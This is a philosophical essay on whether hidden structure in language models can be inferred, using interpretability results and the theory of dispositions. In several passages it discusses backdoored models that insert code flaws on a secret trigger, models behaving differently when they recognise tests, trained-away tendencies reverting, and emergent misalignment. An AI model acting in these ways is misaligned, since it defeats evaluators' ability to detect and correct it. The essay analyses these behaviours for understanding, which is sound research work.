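# Whether belief in unobserved structure inside learned models can be justified

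## What can be inspected in a learned model, and what has to be inferred

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, which an automatic procedure has adjusted using examples. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, are neural networks with billions of these numbers. Anyone with a copy of a network can inspect every number, but this does not reveal how the network produces its behaviour. To explain that, researchers have to propose some structure inside the network, such as a counter or a stored fact, and argue that it produces the behaviour.

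Source code, old email and court rulings often have lines of fixed width, and a model that continues such a text has to end each line in the right place. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, does this reliably. On prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, it predicts the line breaks with high probability by the third line. Yet its input contains no characters, only a list of integers, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and the integer for "aluminum" doesn't show that the word has eight letters. If the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42, the model writes "tin", which still fits, but starts a new line before "aluminum", which with its space would bring the line to 51.

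*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) attributes a language model's ability to break lines at a consistent width to an internal character count. According to the paper, the early layers add up the lengths of the tokens in the current line. A later step compares the total with the width of the previous lines, and the model then compares the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to produce. The model represents the count as a position along a curve in six dimensions of its internal state, rather than as a single stored number, and nobody could find that curve just by opening the model's file and looking. Is it reasonable to believe in this curve, or in similar structure where nobody has looked or where looking would not help?

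### Weights, activations and training

A network with one input, two inner units and one output has only four weights, so it can be written out in full. A weight is a number that multiplies a value as it passes from one unit to the next. Suppose the weights from the input to the inner units are 1 and −1, and the weights from the inner units to the output are both 1. Each inner unit passes on what it receives if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. An input of 3 gives the inner units the values 3 and 0, and an input of −3 gives them 0 and 3. The output is 3 in both cases. The network computes the absolute value, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The values of the inner units are called activations, and unlike the weights, they depend on the input.

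A language model's activations at one position in a text are a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. When researchers describe a "direction" or a "curve" inside a model, they mean a direction or curve in this space.

A program sets the weights of a large network through training. It starts from random weights, compares the network's output on an example with the desired output, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many millions of times. For a language model, the desired output is at first the next token of an existing text. Developers design this procedure but not what the network learns from it, which in almost all cases they do not understand, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

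### How researchers look inside

Inspection means examining a model's weights and activations, altering them if necessary, rather than only observing its outputs. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability. Outputs can mislead, including a model's account of its own workings. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, then asked how it had got 95. The model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The researchers inferred from its internals that it had used two parallel paths, one that estimated the total at around 92 and another that determined that the last digit was 5.

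A probe is a small separate model, often a linear formula, that researchers train to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. A linear probe recovered the character count almost perfectly from Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations after the first layer (an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect). Such a result shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it or that it lies along a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues went on to find that the character count lies along a curve.

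In an intervention, a researcher changes an internal value and observes the effect on the output. If the lower unit of the four-weight network is held at 0, every negative input gives 0 and positive inputs give the same outputs as before. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, deleting the part of the activations that carries the character count seriously damaged the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break, and substituting the average activations from a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

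A circuit is a part of the network's computational graph, the map of which components feed into which, that supposedly carries out one behaviour. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues traced a path from elements for Dallas to elements for Texas to elements that promote the word "Austin", along with a direct path from Dallas to Austin. They did the tracing in a stand-in network that is easier to interpret but copies the original imperfectly, so they treat each traced path as a hypothesis until an intervention on the original model supports it. When they suppressed the Texas elements in the original model and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

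A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They then label each entry by looking at the texts that activate it. In a ten-million-entry dictionary from a related method, Gurnee and colleagues found ten entries that respond to successive ranges of character positions in a line of text, such as about 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. Researchers disagree about whether models themselves use the entries of such dictionaries. An entry is usually called a "feature", but researchers also use that word for the property of the input to which the entry responds. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) advise distinguishing the entry, as the internal vehicle, from the property, as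 the content it carries.

No technique on this list reveals a mechanism on its own. A probe, for example, can only test for a quantity that somebody has thought of. Gurnee and colleagues began with only probes and interventions and made little progress, in hindsight because they had trained their probes on quantities other than the ones the model cleanly represents.

### Visible parts, unseen organisation

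Philosophers of science generally take a mechanism to be a set of parts and activities, organised so as to produce some phenomenon. In a neural network, researchers can observe the parts and activities but have to infer the organisation. They can read and alter a network's internal states at will, which they cannot do with a brain, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The parts of a network are therefore not open to the kind of doubt that applies to electrons, the stock example of an unobservable thing in the philosophy of science. Physicists infer electrons from tracks in detectors and currents in wires, and a sceptic can accept every track and still doubt that the particle exists.

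Engineers build a network from neurons, layers and attention heads (which carry information between tokens), but Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that none of these corresponds well to a distinct function. Researchers therefore have to choose how to divide the network into parts. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to do this, since biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the true one. A sceptic about the counting curve can thus accept every number in the file and the result of every intervention, and deny only that grouping those numbers into "a count" reflects anything beyond the researchers' convenience. Providing more numbers would not answer that objection.

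### Total ground and compact ground

In the philosophy of dispositions, the ground of a disposition is the property that makes a thing respond as it does under given conditions. The bonding in glass, for example, makes it shatter when struck. A network trivially has a ground, because its weights and architecture (the layout of units and connections) determine its output for any input. Together they are the total ground of everything the network does. Someone who says only that "something in there" produces a behaviour is claiming no more than that this total ground exists.

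A compact ground is a structure inside the network that produces a given behaviour and can be described far more briefly than the weights. For the four-weight network, the total ground is the list 1, −1, 1, 1 together with the layout. The compact ground is that one unit passes on positive inputs, the other passes on negative inputs with their sign reversed, and the output adds the two. If the weights were instead 1.3, −0.7, 0.9 and 2.1, the network would multiply positive inputs by 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17 and negative inputs by −0.7 × 2.1 = −1.47. It would still have a total ground, but "it takes the absolute value" would be only roughly true, and an exact description would also need the two multipliers.

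An explanation much shorter than the full list of weights saves little when a network has four weights, but with billions, nobody can understand the network without one, and it may not exist. Suppose that a large network has memorised random yes-or-no answers to a million questions. Its weights produce every answer, but for nearly all such lists, no description much shorter than the list itself would reproduce it, so there is no rule inside for a researcher to find. Reliable behaviour therefore shows that the weights as a whole produce the answers, but not that a shorter explanation exists.

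Line-breaking looks more promising than the memorised list. Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at 28 different widths and the model adapted to each, which suggests that many passages share some computation. It is less clear how short a description of that computation can be. The model represents the count as a simple curve, but many attention heads each supply a piece of it. Lindsey and colleagues report that their most consistent finding is the complexity of the model's mechanisms, even in simple contexts, and suspect that only an overwhelmingly large causal graph would describe them faithfully.

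### Four ways for structure to be out of reach

People who call a model's inner structure inaccessible may be referring to any of four different obstacles, and removing one would not remove the others.

A model's internals may be inaccessible because its owner withholds the weights. A hospital that uses Claude 3.5 Haiku through Anthropic's public interface can send text and read the replies, but it cannot fit a probe to the first layer, though Anthropic's staff can. A contract or a law could quickly remove this barrier, which has no bearing on what the model's structure is like.

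Someone with full access to a model may still lack the time or computing power to inspect it fully. In a model with 1,000 attention heads, finding the smallest set of heads that produces a behaviour by testing every possible set would take 2<sup>1000</sup> trials, a number with 302 digits. Practical methods take shortcuts, but these still need a lot of computation. Barez and colleagues note that training a stand-in network of the kind Lindsey and colleagues used can require thousands of processor-hours for a model with 9 billion weights, and they consider doing the same for the largest models intractable for now.

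Even with unrestricted access and unlimited computing, no column in the file would be labelled "character count". The structure is a theoretical posit. Saying that part of the activations represents the count is a claim about that part's role in the model, which goes beyond any of the numbers. Barez and colleagues give the example of labelling a feature a "borzoi detector", which may reflect the labeller's subjective choice. Evidence can still support a posit, often strongly. The interventions on the character count provide such evidence, because the hypothesis implied in advance which predictions should get worse and which should not.

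Some rival accounts of a model may be impossible to tell apart by any evidence. Imagine a network whose training texts all had lines of exactly 50 characters, with one inner value that tracks the position in the line. The value could stand for the characters used or the characters left, which always add up to 50. A probe that recovers one recovers the other, and an intervention that raises one lowers the other by the same amount, so no experiment on the network could favour either answer. One reply is that these are the same hypothesis in different words. Gurnee and colleagues treat their own case this way, describing the character count both as ten discrete features and as a single continuous curve, and taking the two descriptions as equivalent. This reply is harder to defend when the rival accounts describe different algorithms. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes a shift in the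 field from seeking one minimal circuit to characterising whole families of mechanisms that work.

A stand-off between rival explanations can look permanent even when further work can move the question forward, as it did in a case that Barez and colleagues recount. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) explained the algorithm in small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. Wu and colleagues (2025) then found both incomplete and gave a broader account that covers them.

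### How much anyone has explained so far

No one knows what percentage of a large model researchers understand. Barez and colleagues, whose survey runs to mid-2026, write that current methods explain "only a fraction of model behaviour", but they don't give a figure. To illustrate the danger of incomplete analysis, they describe one that covers 30% of a model's computations, and they add that this number is hypothetical and assumes that coverage could be measured.

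The closest available estimate of how much can be inspected comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even in those cases, they say, their findings capture a small fraction of the mechanisms at work, and they chose the published cases because the method had succeeded on them. It is also hard to interpret the absence of a feature. In about half of the rhyming poems they examined, they found features for a planned rhyme word before the line began. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or their dictionary may have lacked a feature for the word.

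Other reviews agree that the detailed successes are limited in scope. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that most thorough circuit analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, find that most research addresses only parts of the goal of reverse-engineering a network. Most circuit methods explain why a model produced one particular token, and Barez and colleagues report that researchers still find it hard to trace behaviour that unfolds over many tokens.

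## Dispositions and the properties that ground them

A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and sugar is soluble even while it is dry. Fragility and solubility are dispositions. A disposition is the property of being prone to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. Philosophers call the condition the stimulus and the response the manifestation. For solubility, the stimulus is contact with water and the manifestation is dissolving. Fragility is harder to pin down because its stimulus and manifestation both vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the examples of fragile things that break when twisted or shaken as well as when struck, and of a house of cards, which is fragile although it collapses instead of shattering. Philosophers therefore often work with dispositions whose names specify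 both the stimulus and the manifestation, such as the disposition to break when struck.

Many claims about language models are claims about dispositions. To call a model honest or cautious is to say something about what it would do. Forethought's *The importance of AI character* defines an AI system's character as "a set of stable behavioural dispositions". A developer can test for these, as a glassmaker can test for fragility by striking a few glasses, but the developer also needs an account of how the test results relate to the property being tested for. Philosophers have worked on that relation for decades, and the most obvious account of it is wrong.

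### The simple conditional analysis

In the 1930s Rudolf Carnap tried to define solubility using only observation and elementary logic. His rule was that if something is put into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves, which leaves open whether sugar that never gets wet is soluble. Defining "soluble" simply as "if it is put into water, it dissolves" is worse, because an iron bar that never touches water would count as soluble. In elementary logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false.

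Philosophers turned instead to counterfactuals, statements about what would happen. On the simple conditional analysis, x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M if C. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine endorsed it, and it gives the right answers for the dry sugar and the dry iron bar.

C. B. Martin found cases in which the simple analysis fails. Suppose a wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a device, the electro-fink, that senses when a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live just in time. The wire would conduct if something touched it, so on the simple analysis it is live, but it is actually dead. The device can also run in reverse and make a live wire dead at the moment of contact. That wire is live but would not conduct. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), calls a disposition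 "finkish" if it would vanish as soon as anyone tested it, and he points out that a fast circuit breaker is enough to produce one.

A different problem arises when a fragile glass is wrapped in packing material. The glass would not break if struck, though it seems as fragile as before. The packing doesn't change the glass's structure, but it blocks the process by which a blow would break it. Philosophers call this kind of interference a mask.

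In the case of the Hater of Styrofoam, a styrofoam dish is not fragile but would still break if struck. The Hater, who is within earshot, would recognize the distinctive sound and come and tear the dish apart. He is a mimic of fragility because the dish would break only through his intervention.

Some philosophers keep the simple analysis and dispute these verdicts. Sungho Choi argues that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, but is still disposed to break when struck without packing, and that the simple analysis handles this second disposition correctly. Against this sort of reply, Lewis describes a sorcerer who watches over one glass from a production line. He is resolved to cast a protective spell if anything ever strikes it, but until then he does nothing, so his glass is an exact duplicate of the others. If an object's dispositions depend only on its intrinsic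 properties (what it is like apart from its surroundings) and the laws of nature, his glass is as fragile as the rest, even though it would not break if struck.

Unlike glasses, models often have exact duplicates, since anyone can copy a file of weights. A company might run one copy of a model behind a filter that deletes dangerous replies and another copy with no filter. Anyone who judges the copies by the replies that reach users will conclude that the first is more cautious, although the two files are identical. Similarly, Lewis describes Willie, a weakling and a pacifist whose very big brother hurts anyone who bothers him. The disposition to hurt Willie's enemies belongs to the brother. In the same way, the caution that the filter adds belongs to the filter, or to the whole product, and a thief who copied only the weights would not get it.

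Not all dispositions are intrinsic. A key can lose its disposition to open a certain front door when the owner changes the lock, even though the key stays the same. But someone who asks what a model's weights will do in a new setting is asking about an intrinsic disposition.

### An intrinsic property that must be retained

Lewis repaired the analysis by adding a property of the object. On his account, slightly simplified, x is disposed to M when C if and only if x has an intrinsic property B such that, if C happened and x kept B for long enough, C and B together would cause x to M.

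The live wire with the reversed electro-fink has such a property, perhaps its free electrons. If a conductor touched the wire and the wire kept that property, current would flow, so the wire is live. It no longer matters that the device would remove the property. The dead wire has no such property until the device supplies it, so it is not live.

Lewis's full version adds a clause to exclude objects that have only some of the properties needed for the response. Suppose breaking requires both B and B′, and a glass has only B but would instantly gain B′ if struck. B would then be a cause of the breakage, but the glass was not fragile before the blow. Lewis therefore requires B to be the complete cause as far as the object's intrinsic properties are concerned.

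The repair does less well with the packed glass, which would keep its molecular structure after the blow and still not break. It also does not help with the styrofoam dish, because the structure that gives the dish its distinctive sound is intrinsic, survives the blow and helps to cause the breakage by summoning the Hater. The table compares the usual judgement about each case with the results of the two analyses.

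| Case | Usual judgement | Simple analysis | Lewis's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live wire, reversed electro-fink | Live | Not live | Live |
| Dead wire, electro-fink | Not live | Live | Not live |
| Fragile glass in packing | Disposed to break | Not disposed | Not disposed |
| Styrofoam dish near the Hater | Not disposed to break | Disposed | Disposed |

Lewis thought that masks and mimics raised only the question of which stimulus and response a word specifies. "Poison" should mean something that kills if swallowed without its antidote. "Fragile" may require breaking by a certain direct and standard process, which would exclude the Hater's intervention. Other words don't require a direct process. HIV counts as a lethal virus even though it kills by letting other infections in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies a tension between this approach and the principle that Lewis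 used in the sorcerer case. If the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without packing, an unpacked duplicate has a disposition that the packed glass lacks.

Busck Gundersen (2017) examined a range of defences of the analysis against masks and mimics and rejected them all, concluding that some fail and the others threaten to make Lewis's additions redundant. Schlosser is more hopeful in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*. He replaces the requirement that the object keep B with an independence requirement, under which the stimulus must not add or remove B except through the process that produces the response. He argues that a similar condition on the stimulus and the response handles masks.

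David Manley and Ryan Wasserman dropped the single conditional. On their account, x is disposed to M in C if it would M in a suitable proportion of the possible situations in which C holds. A glass is fragile because it would break in most situations in which something strikes it, even if packing or a sorcerer protects it in a few. Their account also allows one glass to be more fragile than another. However, the proportion is hard to define, because there are infinitely many situations and no agreed way to weight them.

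Machine-learning researchers face the same difficulty when they define what a model can do. *The Master Key Hypothesis (2026)* counts a capability as present if the model's average score, over a chosen range of questions and prompts, stays well above a baseline, even after small rewordings. This definition is close to Manley and Wasserman's account, and whoever picks the questions sets the weighting. A model could meet the definition on one range but not another.

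### How behavioural tests can misread a model

The easiest case to describe is a behaviour whose trigger never occurs. Suppose a model writes secure code unless the prompt contains a particular 12-character string, in which case it inserts a flaw. With 95 characters on a keyboard, there are about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> such strings, and a tester who tried a million a second would need about 17 billion years to try them all. The simple analysis correctly attributes the disposition to this model, because the model would insert the flaw if someone typed the string. It is a mistake to treat clean test results as evidence that the model has no such disposition.

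The behaviour can arise without anyone planting it on purpose. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Zershaaneh Qureshi describes experiments in which a "student" model learned from numbers that a "teacher" model generated, and partly picked up the teacher's preference for an animal. She warns that unwanted traits could pass between models in this way and stay hidden until something triggers them.

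A tendency that later training has suppressed is harder to classify. After pretraining a language model on existing text, developers train it further to be helpful and to refuse certain requests. If the model then stops giving a dangerous answer, the further training may have removed the source of the answer or only counteracted it. Adding a spare third inner unit to the four-weight network, which computes the absolute value of its input, can illustrate the difference. The new unit responds to negative inputs exactly as the second does, but its output weight is 0. Further training to make the network output 0 for all negative inputs could change the second unit's output weight from 1 to 0, or change the third unit's from 0 to −1 so that it cancels the second.

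The two changed networks give the same output for every input, so no behavioural test could tell them apart. But if somebody deletes the third unit, the first network still gives 0 for an input of −3, while the second goes back to giving 3. More training might also partly undo the second change by accident. If it moved the cancelling weight from −1 to −0.5, the output for −3 would be 1.5.

*Alignment Pretraining (2026)* cites evidence that something similar happens in language models. Ji and colleagues (2025) found that models resist further training and revert to tendencies learned in pretraining, an effect they call alignment elasticity. Their finding doesn't show that every old tendency survives, or where in the weights a surviving tendency would be.

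The cancelling unit resembles the packing around the glass, except that it is part of the network. Choi holds that an object is not fragile if its own structure would stop it from breaking, while Randolph Clarke and others think such an object can still be fragile. A developer does not need to settle this dispute, because both sides can agree that the second network would return to its old outputs after a small change to one weight and that the first would not. That disposition should concern anyone who plans to train the model again or to release its weights to people who might.

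A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. For example, a model might refuse to help with a fraud if the prompt looks like an evaluation but help if it looks real. The test then introduces something closer to a mask than a fink, because running it does not change the model's weights, so whatever would produce the help is still there. In Lewis's style, one could correctly say that the model is disposed to help with fraud when asked outside a test. But the tester cannot easily produce that condition, since any request the tester makes is part of a test.

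Whether models can tell tests from real use is a separate question from how often they do. In one experiment, researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models answered more accurately than chance, and the researchers called this "evaluation awareness". *Lessons from a Chimp (2025)* cites the phrase as an example of mentalistic language that the findings do not justify. A model that can sort transcripts on request may never use that ability when answering ordinary prompts.

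Tests can also err in the other direction. If a tester tells a model to pursue a goal at any cost and the model then lies, the lie may come from a general readiness to play whatever role the prompt sets. In that case the model, like the styrofoam dish, produces the right response by the wrong route, and it might not lie without the instruction. Whether the route matters depends on the question. Someone asking whether a criminal could get the model to lie will care only that it does, just as a doctor cares that HIV kills, whatever the route.

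Training can act like the electro-fink when evaluators test a model for hidden abilities. They sometimes train the model briefly on examples of a task and see whether its performance jumps. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (adjusting the activations) can bring out, from absent ones, which a model has to acquire through training. If performance jumps, the training may have revealed an ability the model already had, or it may have created one, as the electro-fink makes a dead wire live. The clause about complete causes also applies here, because a model may already have most of what a task requires and the training may supply the rest.

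In each of these cases, the observable outputs fit more than one account of the model. Lewis's repair gives the wrong answer about masks, but it still shows where to look for the difference. Whether a model has a disposition depends on a property it already has, whether or not the trigger ever comes. The flaw-inserting model contains whatever connects the string to the flaw, and an investigator could in principle find it without typing the string. The investigator can also ask whether the part of the network that produced the old answers still works in the case of the covered tendency, and what was in the weights before the test in the case of the training test.

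Lewis considered whether B could be the entire intrinsic character of the glass, held fixed, and rejected the idea because a glass that could not bend, vibrate or deform would not break when struck. A network avoids this problem because its weights stay fixed in use while its activations change. Its total ground can therefore serve as B for every disposition it has, which satisfies Lewis's analysis but does not explain any particular behaviour. Finding out whether later training removed a tendency or covered it requires a more compact B, and the analysis does not guarantee that there is one short enough to describe.

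### What counts as a causal basis

Lewis calls B a causal basis of the disposition. *Three theses about dispositions* (Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, 1982) gives the standard definition of a causal basis as a property, or a complex of properties, that together with the stimulus is "a causally operative sufficient condition" for the manifestation. "Sufficient" means that, given the laws of nature, the manifestation must follow whenever the basis and the stimulus are both present. "Operative" means that the basis, together with the stimulus, actually causes the manifestation. The colour of a glass may always accompany the bonding that lets it shatter, but the colour does not cause the shattering.

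Some dispositions are probabilistic, and their basis has to suffice only for the relevant probability of the response. Language models' dispositions are usually of this kind, because the weights and the preceding text fix a probability for each possible next token, and one is then drawn at random according to those probabilities. A model that refuses a certain request 95 times in 100 has a basis for that rate, and one compliant answer does not show that the basis is missing.

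Williams and colleagues note that we can't tell how a model turns inputs into outputs just from its success at doing so. For example, two small networks both take two positive numbers, a and b, and return the larger. As before, their inner units turn negative values into 0.

The first network has two inner units. One receives a and the other receives b − a, and the output is their sum. For 3 and 5, the units hold 3 and 2, so the output is 5. In effect, the network takes the first number and adds any amount by which the second exceeds it. The second network has three inner units, which receive a + b, a − b and b − a, and its output is half their sum. For 3 and 5, the units hold 8, 0 and 2, so the output is again 5. This network averages the two numbers and adds half the gap between them.

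The two networks give the same output for every pair of positive numbers, so someone has to intervene to tell them apart. With inputs of 3 and 5, holding the unit that receives b − a at 0 makes the first network return 3 and the second return 4. Philosophers use the term "multiple realisation" when one disposition, here the disposition to return the larger number, has different causal bases in different things. Fragility is another example, since some objects are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between their molecules.

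Benchmark scores are a looser example of the same thing. *Machine Psychometrics (2026)* points out that a single accuracy score doesn't show whether a model answered a question correctly by robust reasoning, by completing a memorised pattern, by searching with a tool or through a lucky association between words. But a model that reasons and one that relies on memory probably don't share a disposition in the way the two networks do. Their answers agree on the benchmark questions but may well differ if someone rewords them.

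*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks (2026)* describes the relation between circuits and algorithms in large networks as many-to-many, since several circuits can carry out one algorithm and several algorithms can fit one circuit. The paper therefore looks for a way to decide whether two models use the same algorithm without first stating what the algorithm is.

### Is a disposition the same thing as its basis?

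David Armstrong argued that a disposition is identical to the property that grounds it. He held that a disposition is by definition whatever plays a certain causal role, such as making things break when struck. Science discovers that a certain molecular structure plays that role, so fragility is that structure, much as the author of an anonymous letter is whoever turns out to have written it. Philosophers call this a type-identity theory because the identity holds between kinds of property. On this theory, fragility clearly helps to cause the breakage, since the structure does.

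Multiple realisation is a serious problem for the view that a disposition is identical to its basis. If the disposition to return the larger number were identical to both the add-the-excess mechanism and the average-plus-half-the-gap mechanism, the two mechanisms would be identical to each other, and they are not. A defender can reply that "fragile" is a loose word for several similar dispositions, each with its own basis. That is plausible for glass and china, which break in slightly different ways, but less plausible for the two networks, because their outputs don't differ at all.

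Stephen Mumford's token-identity theory identifies each instance of a disposition with an instance of some basis, but gives up the identity between kinds of disposition and kinds of basis. Each of the two networks' dispositions is therefore identical with that network's own mechanism, which leaves open whether the two mechanisms are of the same kind. Elizabeth Prior objected that she could not see what an "instance" was supposed to be if the same instance can belong to two different properties.

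Prior and Frank Jackson held that a disposition is the second-order property of having some property or other that plays the right causal role. On this view, both networks have exactly the same disposition, as two doors can both be locked, one by a bolt and the other by a magnet. But the disposition then seems to have no causal effect of its own. The bolt or the magnet keeps the door shut, and the fact that the door has some lock adds no force. Prior and colleagues accepted this and concluded that dispositions are causally impotent. Lewis said he would side with Prior if forced to choose, but he did not want to call fragility impotent. He suggested that a glass's having the molecular structure and its having the second-order property are a single event, which causes the breakage once.

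The choice of account mostly affects how people who study models should report a result. Suppose researchers find the mechanism behind one model's refusals, and a second model refuses all the same requests. On Prior and Jackson's account, the two models share a tendency, and the researchers have found its basis in one of them. On Armstrong's account, the models may have different tendencies that go by the same name, and someone would have to examine the second model to find out. The researchers cannot assume that the second model works like the first on either of these accounts or on Mumford's.

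### The dormitive virtue objection

In Molière's play *Le Malade imaginaire*, a candidate in medicine explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive virtue, a power to cause sleep. The audience laughs because the answer only restates the question. Some philosophers have concluded from this that a disposition can never explain its own manifestation, because the two are connected by meaning rather than by cause. Part of what "fragile" means, for example, is that a thing breaks under suitable conditions.

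"The model refuses because it has a refusal tendency" can be mocked in the same way. The sentence is a little informative, because it implies three things that could be false: the refusal was not a fluke of the random draw, it did not come from a filter outside the model, and the model will probably refuse similar requests too. But it doesn't identify what in the model produces the refusal or what would stop it, which is usually what people want explained. On the second-order account, it means only that the model has some property that makes it refuse, and the total ground already ensures that.

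In a 2026 post, Anthropic proposed that training after pretraining refines a character, the Assistant, which the language model has learned to portray, and that this character's traits largely account for how the system behaves. Explaining the system's politeness only by saying that the Assistant is polite would be appealing to a dormitive virtue. But the proposal also attributes many behaviours to a single character, so training that alters one trait might be expected to shift others. The post also discusses a rival view, in which the model has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only to serve them. A polite reply fits both views equally well, but they suggest different things about how the model would act if politeness stopped serving those aims.

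An explanation escapes the objection when it identifies the basis by something other than the behaviour it is meant to explain. For example, opium puts people to sleep because it contains morphine, which chemists can detect without giving it to anyone. OpenAI has tried to do something similar for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area makes it misbehave in others. It attributes the effect to a strengthened "misaligned persona". That phrase alone explains hardly more than Molière's "dormitive virtue", but OpenAI links it to a pattern in the model's internal activity and hopes to use the pattern as an early warning during training. If the pattern can appear before any bad answers do, it can also be absent when they come, so the explanation could turn out to be wrong.

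## Whether a ground may be assumed where none has been found

People knew that glass was fragile long before anyone knew about chemical bonds, and they were right to suppose that something in the glass made it break. Similarly, developers of language models often know from tests that a model refuses certain requests but have not found what makes it refuse. It seems obvious that something must. Some philosophers have tried to prove that every possible disposition has a ground of this kind, while others think that some dispositions, perhaps including those of electrons, have no separate ground.

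### The argument from determinism

Prior and colleagues hold that every disposition must have a causal basis. Their argument starts with deterministic worlds, in which the laws of nature and the state of things at one time allow only one future. McKitrick (1999) quotes the argument and goes through it step by step in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*.

Prior and colleagues take "the glass is fragile" to mean that the glass would break just after a knock. To check this for a glass that nobody has knocked, they consider the possible situation most like the actual one except that somebody knocks the glass. The same laws hold there, because changing them would be a needless difference from the actual situation. Those laws, together with the earlier state of things, settle whether the glass breaks. If the glass is fragile, it breaks in that situation, so some earlier condition was sufficient for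 the breakage and produced it. The glass therefore has a causal basis for breaking. Prior and colleagues then extend the argument to worlds in which causes fix only the probability of an effect.

McKitrick objects that determinism is a claim about which events follow which, not about what causes them. In principle, a glass could break after every knock without anything causing it to break. The argument therefore needs the further premise that every event has a sufficient cause. She allows that this may be a minor oversight, and few people would reject the premise for glasses or computers.

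Her more serious worry is that the argument does not show that the sufficient condition lies inside the glass, since a condition made up entirely of facts about the surroundings would satisfy every step. Prior and colleagues concede that they have not shown the basis to be intrinsic, "only that it exists". Hoffman, in *Must Dispositions Have a Basis?*, defends the stronger claim that a physical object with a disposition necessarily has some intrinsic characteristic that gives it the disposition. He therefore has to answer J. L. Mackie, who argued that two objects could share all their intrinsic properties and still differ in their dispositions.

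The argument also allows a disposition to be its own basis. The glass's fragility may be all that the glass contributes to the breakage. Prior and colleagues try to exclude this with separate arguments that a disposition is never identical to its basis. One of these arguments is that different structures can make different objects fragile. McKitrick answers that fragility might have a separate basis in some objects and none in others.

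Prior and colleagues also argue that an object could have the bonding that makes glass fragile, the supposed basis, without being fragile, because some other internal feature swamps the bonding's effect. McKitrick replies that the extra feature may only mask the fragility, as packing material does. If it really removes the fragility, then the bonding was never sufficient for breaking, so it was not the basis as Prior and colleagues define it. Their definition requires a basis to include the absence of anything that would cancel its effect.

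### Bare dispositions

McKitrick calls a disposition bare if no other property of the object causes the response. A glass with bare fragility would break when struck, and no fact about its bonds would explain why. She sees no contradiction in this. Scientists might have a nearly complete list of an object's properties and what each one causes, yet find nothing on it that accounts for a response the object reliably gives under certain conditions. She argues that adding the disposition to the list would then be more natural than denying that the object has it. In *Four Theories of Pure Dispositions*, Bauer names Alexander Bird, Brian Ellis, George Molnar and Stephen Mumford as others who accept that such dispositions are possible, or something close to it.

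Critics ask what would make a claim about a bare disposition true. Consider the claim that a dry sugar cube would dissolve in water. The cube is not dissolving, but its chemistry would ordinarily make the claim true. If its solubility were bare, with no chemistry underlying it, only the solubility itself could make the claim true.

Michael Smith and Daniel Stoljar turn this worry into an argument, which McKitrick sets out. In the actual world, the cube is dry. In two other possible worlds, somebody puts it in water, and it dissolves in one but stays whole in the other. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, to say that the cube would dissolve is to say that the actual world is more similar to the world where it dissolves than to the world where it stays whole. But if the solubility is bare, no intrinsic feature of the actual world explains this similarity. Smith and Stoljar think that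 similarity always depends on intrinsic features, so they reject bare dispositions.

McKitrick replies that a defender of bare dispositions can deny that "soluble" means the same as any counterfactual, since finks and masks already cause trouble for that view. She also points out that things can be similar in their relations, as two people are if both are within a mile of Boston. Her best reply is that Smith and Stoljar assume what they need to prove, because they require facts about what would happen to rest on facts of some other kind, and a defender of bare dispositions denies this requirement.

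In her replies, she defends only the possibility of bare dispositions. She gives no reason to think that the disposition to refuse a request, or to break when struck, is bare. That would require evidence about the particular thing that has the disposition.

### Mumford's Ungrounded Argument

Mumford thinks that physics supplies such evidence. His argument belongs to a dispute about the nature of properties in general. Categoricalists hold that all basic properties are categorical, which means that a thing can have them regardless of what it would do. Shape is the usual example. Dispositionalists hold that the whole nature of a property lies in what it disposes things to do. Since categoricalists usually say that every disposition rests on a categorical property, a single bare disposition would refute them. Mumford's Ungrounded Argument (2006) has four premises:

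1. Some subatomic particles are simple, which means that they have no parts.
2. A simple thing has no lower level of components or properties.
3. The properties of these particles are dispositional.
4. The ground of a disposition can lie only at a lower level.

It follows that these particles have dispositions without grounds.

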